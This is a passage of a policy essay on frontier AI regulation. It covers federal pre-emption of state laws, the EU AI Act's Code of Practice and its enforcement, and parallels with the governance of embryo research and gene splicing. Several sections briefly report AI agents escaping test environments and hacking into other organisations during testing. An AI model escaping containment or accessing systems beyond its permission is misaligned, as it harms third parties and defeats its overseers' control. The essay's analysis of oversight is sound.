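The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law. If it does, the most likely remedy is an order about future conduct, because the FTC can rarely fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can seek penalties if the company later breaks the order. Such an order could make a safety promise binding nationwide without a new statute, but it would bind only that company, and a later commission with different priorities might not enforce it.

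### Whether one national law should replace the state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply wherever a federal law pre-empts it. SB 53 in turn overrides any rules that California's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without replacing them with binding federal rules. Its December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. With the companies, the administration has relied on voluntary measures such as the September 2026 accord, which has no legal penalty for a breach. If a court struck down SB 53 now, large developers would still have their voluntary promise, but it is even weaker than the weak legal duty they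 have under SB 53.

A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offers the states more in return for a three-year bar on state laws, because it includes audits. Audits would supply much of the verification that SB 53 lacks if the auditors had access to the companies' models and staff and did not depend on the companies for future work. Neither this draft nor another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, had become law by early December 2026. Some members of Congress want to go much further and ban superintelligent AI.

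One argument for a single national standard is that a model trained in San Francisco can be misused anywhere. Federal agencies also hold more secret information about weapons than any state does. And because a company cannot easily build a different model for each state, the strictest state may end up setting the rules for the whole country, even though voters elsewhere have no say in its laws.

Companies also complain about the cost of complying with many different laws, but this complaint is stronger for AI laws in general than for these two. The two texts are mostly the same, and their main duties fall on a handful of large companies. Both let officials accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rules are at least as strict. A large legal department could quickly handle the remaining differences, such as the 72-hour and 15-day deadlines for reporting incidents.

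Supporters of state laws argue that somebody has to go first. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois has since also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues think California's experience can give Congress evidence about what works. Some of that evidence emerged within seven months of SB 53 taking effect, when its reporting threshold proved too high to cover the most alarming AI incident of the year.

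States learn less about which rules work when they copy each other's laws. If New York had kept its ban on unreasonable risk, researchers could have compared a state that limited risk with one that only required disclosure. New York also copied any mistakes in California's definitions. States would learn more by varying the parts nobody is sure about. For example, one state could require independent audits and another could set lower reporting thresholds.

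A temporary bar on state laws is easier to defend than a permanent one, since the states could act again if the federal scheme failed. But three years is a long time in this field, about as long as the period from the first White House pledges to the Hugging Face intrusion. A bar limited to laws written specifically for AI might not affect California's suit, because the unfair competition and nuisance laws apply to every business. A broader bar could remove the states' only means of asking a court to change how a developer works, and the FTC would then have to do that job alone.

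## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk whether or not they have promised to, whereas the American laws make large developers keep their written promises. Since August 2026, a regulator has also been able to test the models itself. The Act states developers' duties briefly and leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice written by outside experts.

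### Which models the duties cover

Under the Act, a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market is a "provider", wherever its headquarters are. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises Commission guidelines that set the computing threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^23 operations. Providers of these models must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

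Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure in advance, so the Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. The provider must then notify the Commission.

A provider can contest the presumption. If a start-up trained a model in 2028 with 2 × 10^25 operations, when the leading developers were using a hundred times as many, its model would cross the threshold despite being far behind the frontier. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected many such cases. They asked the Commission for a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, and for a clear statement that the duties concern only risks specific to the most advanced models. They also suggested thresholds based partly on what a model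 can do. The Commission can update the threshold without waiting for legislators to amend the Act.

### From four duties to ten commitments

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and secure the models and their hardware. These duties are standards in Kaplow's sense, since a provider cannot tell from the Act how many tests are enough. The safety chapter of the European Commission's code of practice turns the duties into ten commitments, each divided into measures.

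| Duty in Article 55 | Main commitments in the Code | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | 3 | Give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test |
| Assess and reduce systemic risk | 1, 2, 4 and 5 | Go ahead only if the company judges the risks acceptable |
| Report serious incidents | 9 | Report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days |
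| Secure the model | 6 | State which attackers the defences should stop, including insiders |

The duty to assess and reduce risk requires the most work. Suppose Alder, one of the two imaginary developers from earlier, is training a new model. At least two weeks before release, Alder must have a safety framework that defines capability levels and the safeguards each level requires. The framework must also include an estimate of when Alder's models will pass the highest level they have reached so far. During training, Alder runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, such as each time it has used a certain amount of computation.

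Before release, Alder carries out a full assessment. It must consider the four risks the Code names, such as large-scale cyberattacks, and look for others. For each risk, it works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. If Alder finds a risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

Alder then sends the AI Office a report that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. While the model is among Alder's most capable, the company must usually update the report at least every six months. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay their findings by no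 more than 30 business days.

Companies must give the AI Office the framework without redactions, and every new version must include a changelog with the reasons for each change. This would make the silent revisions that Zhu found much harder to hide from the regulator. Companies have to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

But the AI Office does not approve models before release, as the FDA does with drugs in the United States. A provider only has to deliver its report by the day the model goes on the market. If the office thinks the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can deliver a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The public may therefore be using a model before any official has read the full case for its safety.

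### Reporting an incident in Europe

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

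California's definitions excluded the Hugging Face break-in, but the Code expressly counts cyberattacks as cybersecurity breaches. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to its earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the break-in under the Act. But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

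OpenAI had not reported an earlier incident at all, in which its models escaped from a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it. Latham & Watkins also found the Code unclear about which incidents are serious enough to report, so a company could fail to report one because it honestly misread the Code.

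### Who answers for risk inside the company

Article 55 places its duties on the provider as a whole, so a company could formally comply while each department assumed another was handling the risk. Commitment 8 of the Code is meant to prevent this by dividing the work into four responsibilities. It also describes an arrangement that will satisfy the AI Office if it suits the risks.

At Alder, a committee of the board would oversee how the company manages systemic risk. The head of research would be responsible for managing the risks of the models her teams build. A chief risk officer, who may not also run research or product development, would support and check her work. The head of internal audit would tell the board whether the whole system was working.

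Suppose Alder's testers find that a safeguard against biological misuse fails once in twenty attempts. The head of research has to fix it or argue that the risk is acceptable. The chief risk officer reviews her argument, and he has less reason to accept a weak one because he has no product to ship. The auditor later checks whether they followed the framework, and the board committee can question all three.

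OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed warnings about poor monitoring because the tests had to move fast. A senior manager with no launch date to meet might have listened more carefully, but would still have worked for the same chief executive.

The rest of the commitment concerns resources and culture. Signatories must give risk staff appropriate personnel, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because testers may compete for the same chips as the researchers who train models. Signatories also promise a "healthy risk culture". The Code's suggested indicators include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks. A company can adhere to the Code without meeting every indicator, because they are only examples.

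Even this detailed wording leaves room for argument, because responsibilities are to be allocated "as suitable" and resources are to be "appropriate". The European Commission therefore published a further guide in October 2026, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It focuses on the division of responsibilities, which the Commission considers most in need of clarification, and offers a detailed checklist based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries.

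A sentence in the Act has become a commitment, then a set of measures, then a checklist. Officials can revise the checklist more easily than legislators can revise the Act, which is roughly the approach Schuett and colleagues recommended. But inspectors may check the wrong thing, as certifiers may have done in the chemical industry. An official can quickly confirm that Alder has a chief risk officer, but it is much harder to learn whether anyone listens to him. And unlike the licensed engineer who refuses to sign for a bridge, he gets his authority from the company, which can replace him with someone less likely to object.

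### How the Code was written

The Commission appointed independent experts from industry, universities and public policy to lead the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the work on the safety chapter with six vice-chairs, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Around 1,000 developers, academics, campaigners and others took part in the work on the Code as a whole, or over 1,000 according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*.

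The code took nine months and several drafts to write. According to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), participants could comment on each draft through an online survey and in four working groups. Developers also met the drafters in separate workshops. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. On 1 August, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. The European Parliament did not vote on the code, though it had voted for the Act that provided for such codes.

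The workshops gave companies more access than most other participants had, which was reasonable because developers know which tests are feasible and what their models can do. But developers also had a bargaining advantage that factories and banks lack when a legislature regulates them. A voluntary code is of little use if the main developers refuse to sign it, so each could press for weaker terms by hinting that it might not sign. This threat was limited because a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act.

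The Code's chairs and vice-chairs acknowledged difficult trade-offs but called their own work "the best framework of its kind in the world". They were more critical of the arrangements for keeping the Code current, and asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases.

### What signing gives a company

A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says this means less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance in other ways. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently.

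A company that signs the Code can still be fined. According to Latham & Watkins, the AI Office will consider the company's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount. The office also said that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. The records the Code requires may help a company defend itself if it is sued.

The Act gives stronger protection to companies that follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Suppose the AI Office thinks Alder tested its model badly. If Alder followed a harmonised standard that covers testing, the Act presumes that it complied, and the office has to show otherwise. Following the Code would give Alder good evidence of compliance but no such presumption. Article 55 lets providers rely on the Code until a harmonised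 standard replaces it.

A company that follows neither must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means" and explain to the AI Office how its measures meet the Act's requirements. Latham & Watkins suspects that, for practical reasons, officials will expect something comparable to the Code. The firm also notes that holding such a company to the Code itself would make signing less voluntary.

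The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so many of the smaller signatories may have no duties under it.

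xAI signed only the code's safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the leading Chinese developers, have not signed either. Any of these companies that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must still comply with the Act.

### Companies set their own limits on risk

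Under Commitment 4, a signatory decides which systemic risks are acceptable. It must divide each of the four named risks into measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and users can bypass safeguards. It must justify its criteria to the AI Office. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead, and if necessary withhold or recall the model.

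The Code does not set a maximum acceptable risk. Suppose one company, Alder, will accept a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that its model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people, and another, Birch, will accept 1 in 100. Alder is accepting an average of 0.1 deaths a year and Birch 10. Both could write a framework, give reasons and follow it. The AI Office might not notice the difference, because the Code lets companies express their estimates in words, and both might write "moderate".

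Most of the people such an attack would kill have no connection to either company, so it is hard to see why Birch's executives should choose the 1-in-100 figure, or why a group of appointed experts should let them. The Code asks each company to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" governments and other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and a company can apparently answer that they don't.

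The main argument for the present arrangement is that regulators don't yet know enough to set a numerical limit on risk. Anthropic, with full access to its own models, struggled to tell whether they had crossed its biological-weapons threshold. An official who set a limit of 1 in 10,000 could not check whether a model met it, and companies could produce whatever estimate they needed. Inspectors can at least test models against measurable tiers. AIGI (2025), a research initiative at Oxford University, adds that defining an unacceptable level of risk makes the debate more concrete, because people then have to decide how much risk they will accept.

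This argument is convincing about measurement but only partly answers the objection. A public body can say how much danger it would tolerate even if officials do not know how dangerous a model is. The American nuclear regulator has numerical safety goals, although nobody can measure the chance of a meltdown directly. A published goal would show that Birch's figure was a hundred times too high, even if Birch could still argue about whether its model met the goal.

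Writing the criteria down in advance still has some value in the meantime, because a company that wants to loosen them before releasing a particular model has to revise its framework and explain the change to the AI Office.

The AI Office may also reject a company's criteria. The Act requires providers to reduce systemic risk, and the Code requires their criteria to be "appropriate", so officials who compared Alder's framework with Birch's could tell Birch to improve its criteria. California's law gives officials no such power. If the AI Office used this power often, it would gradually set a common limit for the industry, but through confidential correspondence with companies.

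### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model and require access to it. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is enough for a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

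The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, while California's law sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. The European penalties are therefore large enough to change the result of the race between Alder and Birch, if officials are likely to detect a breach and willing to punish it. The Act also fits the rest of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, with information requests near the base and the loss of the European market at the top. Penalties for older models are further off, because providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line.

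The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. In June, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who led the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the safety unit alone. They also wanted the Commission to pay technical staff much more and recruit them faster, as Britain's AI Security Institute had done.

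Outside experts partly make up for the shortage. The Act created a Scientific Panel of independent experts, which can request information and formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the questions covered security, outside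 evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

In September the Commission became more threatening. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents after their agents hacked into other organisations. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

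*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission's public steps so far are all questions or warnings. Responsive regulation should begin this way, and four months is a short time for a new regulator. But the questions rely on companies to describe their own conduct, and a regulator that only reads reports would be little better placed than California's. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups urged European leaders to let the AI Office use its full powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also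 wanted it to be able to check what companies tell it, such as how much computing they have used or how their models scored in tests.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The agents that attacked other organisations were being tested at the time, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development on models that a company has not yet put on the market. Some lawyers told the press that this puts the incidents outside the AI Office's powers. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a product goes on sale, and that using its powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

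The Commission reads the Act more broadly and says that providers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. This reading fits the purpose of the duties better, since an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers does the same damage whether or not the agent is on sale. The exclusion also looks weaker if the provider is retesting a model it has already released.

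The Code helps less than it seems to. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, accepting that they should manage risk throughout development, including before release. But the Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, not the Code. If a court decided that the Act did not cover testing, that part of the Code would become a voluntary pledge with no penalty for breaking it.

Even if the Commission is right, its strongest power, recalling a model, may not suit the problem. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a company threatened with a recall of one model can say it has switched to another. He suggested that regulators say which precautions they might require, such as cutting models off from the internet until the company has fixed a safety problem. Such a rule would prevent escapes from tests more directly than a recall.

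### How the EU loosened the Act in 2026

A statute is harder to withdraw than a company's promise, but legislators can still weaken it. In July 2026 the EU weakened the AI Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that postponed the duties on "high-risk" AI systems. This category is separate from general-purpose models and includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, as well as AI components in products such as surgical robots.

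The Omnibus moved the start date for the duties on stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and delayed the duties on AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The change came into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A company that had spent two years preparing to comply on time therefore gained little from the work and would have saved money by waiting.

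There was a practical case for delay. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which national authority would be the contact point for enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025. Without a delay, the duties would have taken effect in many countries before anyone was ready to enforce them. But when a government misses its own deadline and then extends the deadlines for companies, companies learn to expect further delays.

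The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, it banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect in December 2026. The Omnibus did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, including those of frontier developers.

Anthropic ended its pledge to pause by publishing a new version of its policy. The EU's change took about eight months from the Commission's proposal and needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Opponents could read the proposal and campaign against it before it became law. Anthropic's critics learned of its decision only after the company had made it, and a new parliament cannot reverse that decision.

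## How embryo research and gene splicing were settled in public

The dispute over postponing part of the EU's AI Act, which legislators settled in public, was mostly about timing. Public procedures have also settled disputes about right and wrong. In the 1980s Britain had to decide whether scientists could experiment on human embryos. A decade earlier, Americans had argued over gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. In both cases, as with the town bypass, experts could supply the facts but had no special authority on how much protection an embryo deserves or how much risk a laboratory's neighbours should accept.

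### Why the losing side should accept a decision

Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) starts from the fact that people often need a common policy even though they sincerely disagree about what it should be. A majority vote treats them as equals because it gives each person's view the same weight. Someone who loses the vote still has a reason to comply, since getting her way would mean her opinion counted for more than other people's.

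In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that on the most basic political questions, citizens should justify laws with reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal people, whatever their religion. "This research may help infertile couples" is such a reason, but "my church forbids it" is not enough by itself. A vote can therefore satisfy Waldron but fail Rawls's test if the majority has only religious reasons to offer.

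Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson's *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) adds that decisions should be provisional. The losers can accept a result more easily if they may reopen it when new evidence or arguments appear. Gutmann and Thompson also ask each side to look for policies that reject as little as possible of what its opponents believe.

### The Warnock Committee

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. Doctors could now create human embryos in a dish, and scientists wanted to study them. In July 1982 the British government asked Mary Warnock, a philosopher, to chair an inquiry into what policies and safeguards should apply. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. Nearly 300 specialists and organisations gave evidence, and the public sent another 695 letters and submissions, according to Hammond-Browning's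 *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (2015).

The committee concluded that no discovery could settle when a human life begins. It considered answers to that question "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements", as *The beginning of becoming a human* explains. It therefore asked a more practical question: up to what stage may people justifiably destroy an embryo?

Its answer was a limit of 14 days after fertilisation. On about the fifteenth day the primitive streak forms, a band of cells that marks where the brain and spinal cord will develop. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to regard as one particular person. This argument does not persuade everyone, since an embryo that might become two people could seem to deserve more protection. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* recounts that an American government advisory board had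 proposed the same limit in 1979.

Scholars disagree about how much the committee relied on weighing benefits against harms. Hammond-Browning calls its approach utilitarian, meaning that it judged policies by their consequences. But *How useful is the concept of the ‘harm threshold’* describes the committee's position as explicitly non-utilitarian and quotes the committee's remark that moral questions also involve "strong sentiments". Both descriptions are partly right, because the committee allowed research for its benefits but set a time limit that no benefit could override.

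The committee's refusal to say when life begins resembles what Rawls later recommended, because the committee avoided religious doctrine and relied on a biological fact that anyone could check. But someone who believes that a person exists from conception will not think the committee left the question open, because a rule that lets scientists destroy a ten-day-old embryo treats it as less than a person. Rawls could reply that his test is what reasonable citizens could accept, not what everyone does accept, but then somebody has to decide which citizens are reasonable.

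Three of Warnock's colleagues on the committee disagreed with her and opposed any research on embryos. Four more opposed creating embryos specially for research, so the committee recommended allowing this by only nine votes to seven. It published the dissents with its report, which gave Parliament an honest picture of the disagreement. But it never published the evidence submitted to it or explained how that evidence had influenced its conclusions, and Hammond-Browning found in 2014 that the House of Commons Library had mislaid most of its copies of the submissions.

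### From a near ban to the 1990 Act

The report appeared in July 1984, and many members of Parliament (MPs) disliked it. In a debate that November, Sir Ian Percival spoke of "widespread unease in the country" (Hansard, 1984). He wanted an early curb on research while Parliament decided, and expected the final decision to depend on each member's conscience and a majority vote.

In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned experiments on IVF embryos. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the time for debate. Meanwhile, two medical research bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority, which applied the 14-day limit without legal power to enforce it.

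Powell also gave the scientists one of their best arguments, according to Theodosiou and Johnson's *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (2011). He abhorred embryo research but approved of preimplantation genetic diagnosis, in which doctors test IVF embryos for inherited diseases before placing any in the womb. Scientists replied that they could not develop the technique without research on embryos. Powell demanded to see evidence of such projects, and work on them increased from 1986. Five days before the House of Commons voted in 1990, a team at London's Hammersmith Hospital announced the first pregnancy achieved with the technique.

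This time MPs supported research by 364 votes to 193. Support had risen by 298 votes since 1985, while opposition had fallen by only 45. The comparison is rough, because the 1987 election had replaced some MPs and the votes concerned different bills. But fewer than half of the 650 MPs voted in 1985, so the scientists may have won mainly by persuading people who had not yet taken a side.

Waldron's theory fits this history poorly, because in 1985 a minority used delay to defeat a ban that a large majority of those voting wanted. Gutmann and Thompson can more easily explain why the eventual decision deserved respect, since Parliament heard evidence for five more years before making a lasting choice. Powell's supporters could fairly answer that scientists went on destroying embryos in the meantime.

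### What Parliament, the regulator and clinicians each decide

In the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, Parliament kept the most contested decision for itself. The Act makes it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days, and no official can license an exception. The limit is based on the appearance of the primitive streak. Scientists may not keep an embryo once the streak has appeared, even if that happens on day 13, and the Act treats it as having appeared by the end of day 14.

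The Act created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to decide on individual projects. *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats* gives the example of Kathy Niakan, a London scientist who applied in September 2015 to edit genes in donated embryos. Parliament had not considered that technique in 1990, but MPs did not need to pass a new law. The HFEA examined her plans and granted a licence in 2016. It had no power to let her keep the embryos for 15 days or transfer them to a womb.

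Clinicians make the decisions that depend most on knowing the patient. Before offering IVF, a clinic has to consider the welfare of any child who may be born, which no statute could define in advance for every family. Under the Act, nobody with a conscientious objection to the work has to take part in it.

Parliament returned to the subject in 2015, when it debated mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, and a mother can pass on faults in it that cause serious disease. *Scientific and Ethical Issues in Mitochondrial Donation* describes how a group in Newcastle adapted a technique first developed in mouse embryos. Doctors move the parents' main DNA into an egg or embryo with a donor's healthy mitochondria, so the child inherits DNA from three people. The House of Commons voted 382 to 128 to allow it. Clinics then needed a licence from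 the HFEA to offer the treatment, and separate approval for each patient.

The United States shows that a proposed limit achieves little unless lawmakers adopt it. The advisory board proposed the 14-day limit in 1979 and a panel supported it in 1994, but it never became federal law. Since 1996 Congress has banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos, but no federal law stops a privately funded laboratory from keeping an embryo past day 14.

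### Scientists pause their own research

American scientists themselves raised the alarm about gene splicing. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine genes from bacteria with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One possible next step was to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A younger scientist, Robert Pollack, phoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Fredrickson (1991) tells the story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, partly as an insider, since he became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, a few months after the Asilomar meeting.

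By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made splicing much easier. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists around the world to pause two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and splicing in DNA from animal viruses. The request had no legal force. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the work.

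They agreed that most work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. These precautions included physical containment, which meant working in more secure laboratories, and biological containment, which meant using weakened microbes that would die if they escaped. Only four or five people raised their hands against the final statement. One of them, Stanley Cohen, protested that he was being asked to approve a text he had not seen.

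NIH's new advisory committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. Like the ethics review boards for medical research, the guidelines relied on the threat of withholding grants.

The scientists at Asilomar showed impressive professional ethics by delaying their own work in a highly competitive field, but the conference was weak as a public procedure. Berg chose the guest list, and the 16 journalists he admitted had to hold their stories until the end. The group Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that such decisions "must not be made without public participation", but the conference never formally discussed it.

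The public worried about more than laboratory accidents. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how many Americans connected gene splicing with older fears about redesigning human beings, and quotes a 1975 New York Times report that mentioned "armies of obedient slaves". The researchers at Asilomar were not planning to redesign anyone, so they limited their discussion to safety. That helped them agree within four days but left the wider worry unanswered, and disputes soon broke out in towns, state legislatures and Congress.

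### The Cambridge citizens' board

One of those disputes took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory for gene splicing. The city council held packed hearings in June and July 1976. It voted five to four to ask for a three-month moratorium on only the experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it.

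Cambridge Day reports that the board had seven members, all residents, including a physician, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. None had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. In December they unanimously recommended letting the research continue under stricter safeguards than NIH required.

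Some of the additions protected the people closest to the hazard. According to the National Library of Medicine, the universities' safety committees had to include representatives of laboratory technicians as well as scientists, and workers had to receive safety training. Proposing these requirements took no expertise in genetics, and a nurse or a clerk may be more likely than a professor to ask whether the person who washes the glassware knows what was in it.

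The board did not persuade everyone. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that the Harvard biologist George Wald still opposed the research, and that the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, was annoyed when he failed to get another 90-day ban. But Vellucci joined the rest of the council in making the board's recommendations law in 1977. The law applied to every laboratory in the city, whoever funded it. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

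### Why Congress passed no law

Members of Congress introduced several bills on gene splicing in 1977. The NIH guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding, so a private company could ignore them. A statute would have covered private companies too.

The bills failed for several reasons. Scientists who had once called for caution lobbied hard against a law, fearing that politicians would write rigid rules that would be hard to undo. Supporters disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local ones such as Cambridge's, much as Congress now disagrees about state AI laws. The evidence also changed. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous gut infection. That September, Senator Edward Kennedy, who had sponsored one of the strictest bills, withdrew his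 support for it, citing new evidence. The guidelines also already covered most of the research, which made it easier for Congress to drop the matter.

NIH began to relax the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978. In the following years it exempted some kinds of experiments from review and passed more decisions to local committees. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* attributes the relaxation to a better understanding of the risks, and notes that the guidelines also influenced private companies. A statute might have protected the public better if the danger had been serious, but it would have been harder to loosen once the danger turned out to be small.

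Flexible rules suited gene splicing because the main dispute was about facts. Experiments could show whether a weakened microbe survived outside the laboratory, and most people who had feared an epidemic would change their minds if it did not. Embryo research raised the question of how much respect a two-week-old embryo deserves, which no experiment can answer. People who reluctantly accepted the research did so partly because scientists and officials could not change the limit without Parliament, and this justified a rigid rule.

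### Objections to the settlements

Biology gives a reason to stop embryo research at about two weeks, and the exact limit of 14 days lets an inspector check a logbook without making a moral judgement. If the law had instead told scientists to stop "before the embryo becomes an individual", each laboratory would have applied its own theory of individuality. Critics can correctly say that nothing important changes in an embryo at the moment it reaches the limit, but the same is true of a person on the birthday when they become old enough to vote.

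A related worry is that Warnock compromised the philosophy to make her conclusions acceptable. *A bioethics for all seasons* uses her report to illustrate the tension between working out in private what is right and presenting views in public that can change policy. A philosopher who wants the truth about embryos may find the report evasive. But the government had asked for policies and safeguards, and a committee can recommend a workable law without a complete theory of what a person is.

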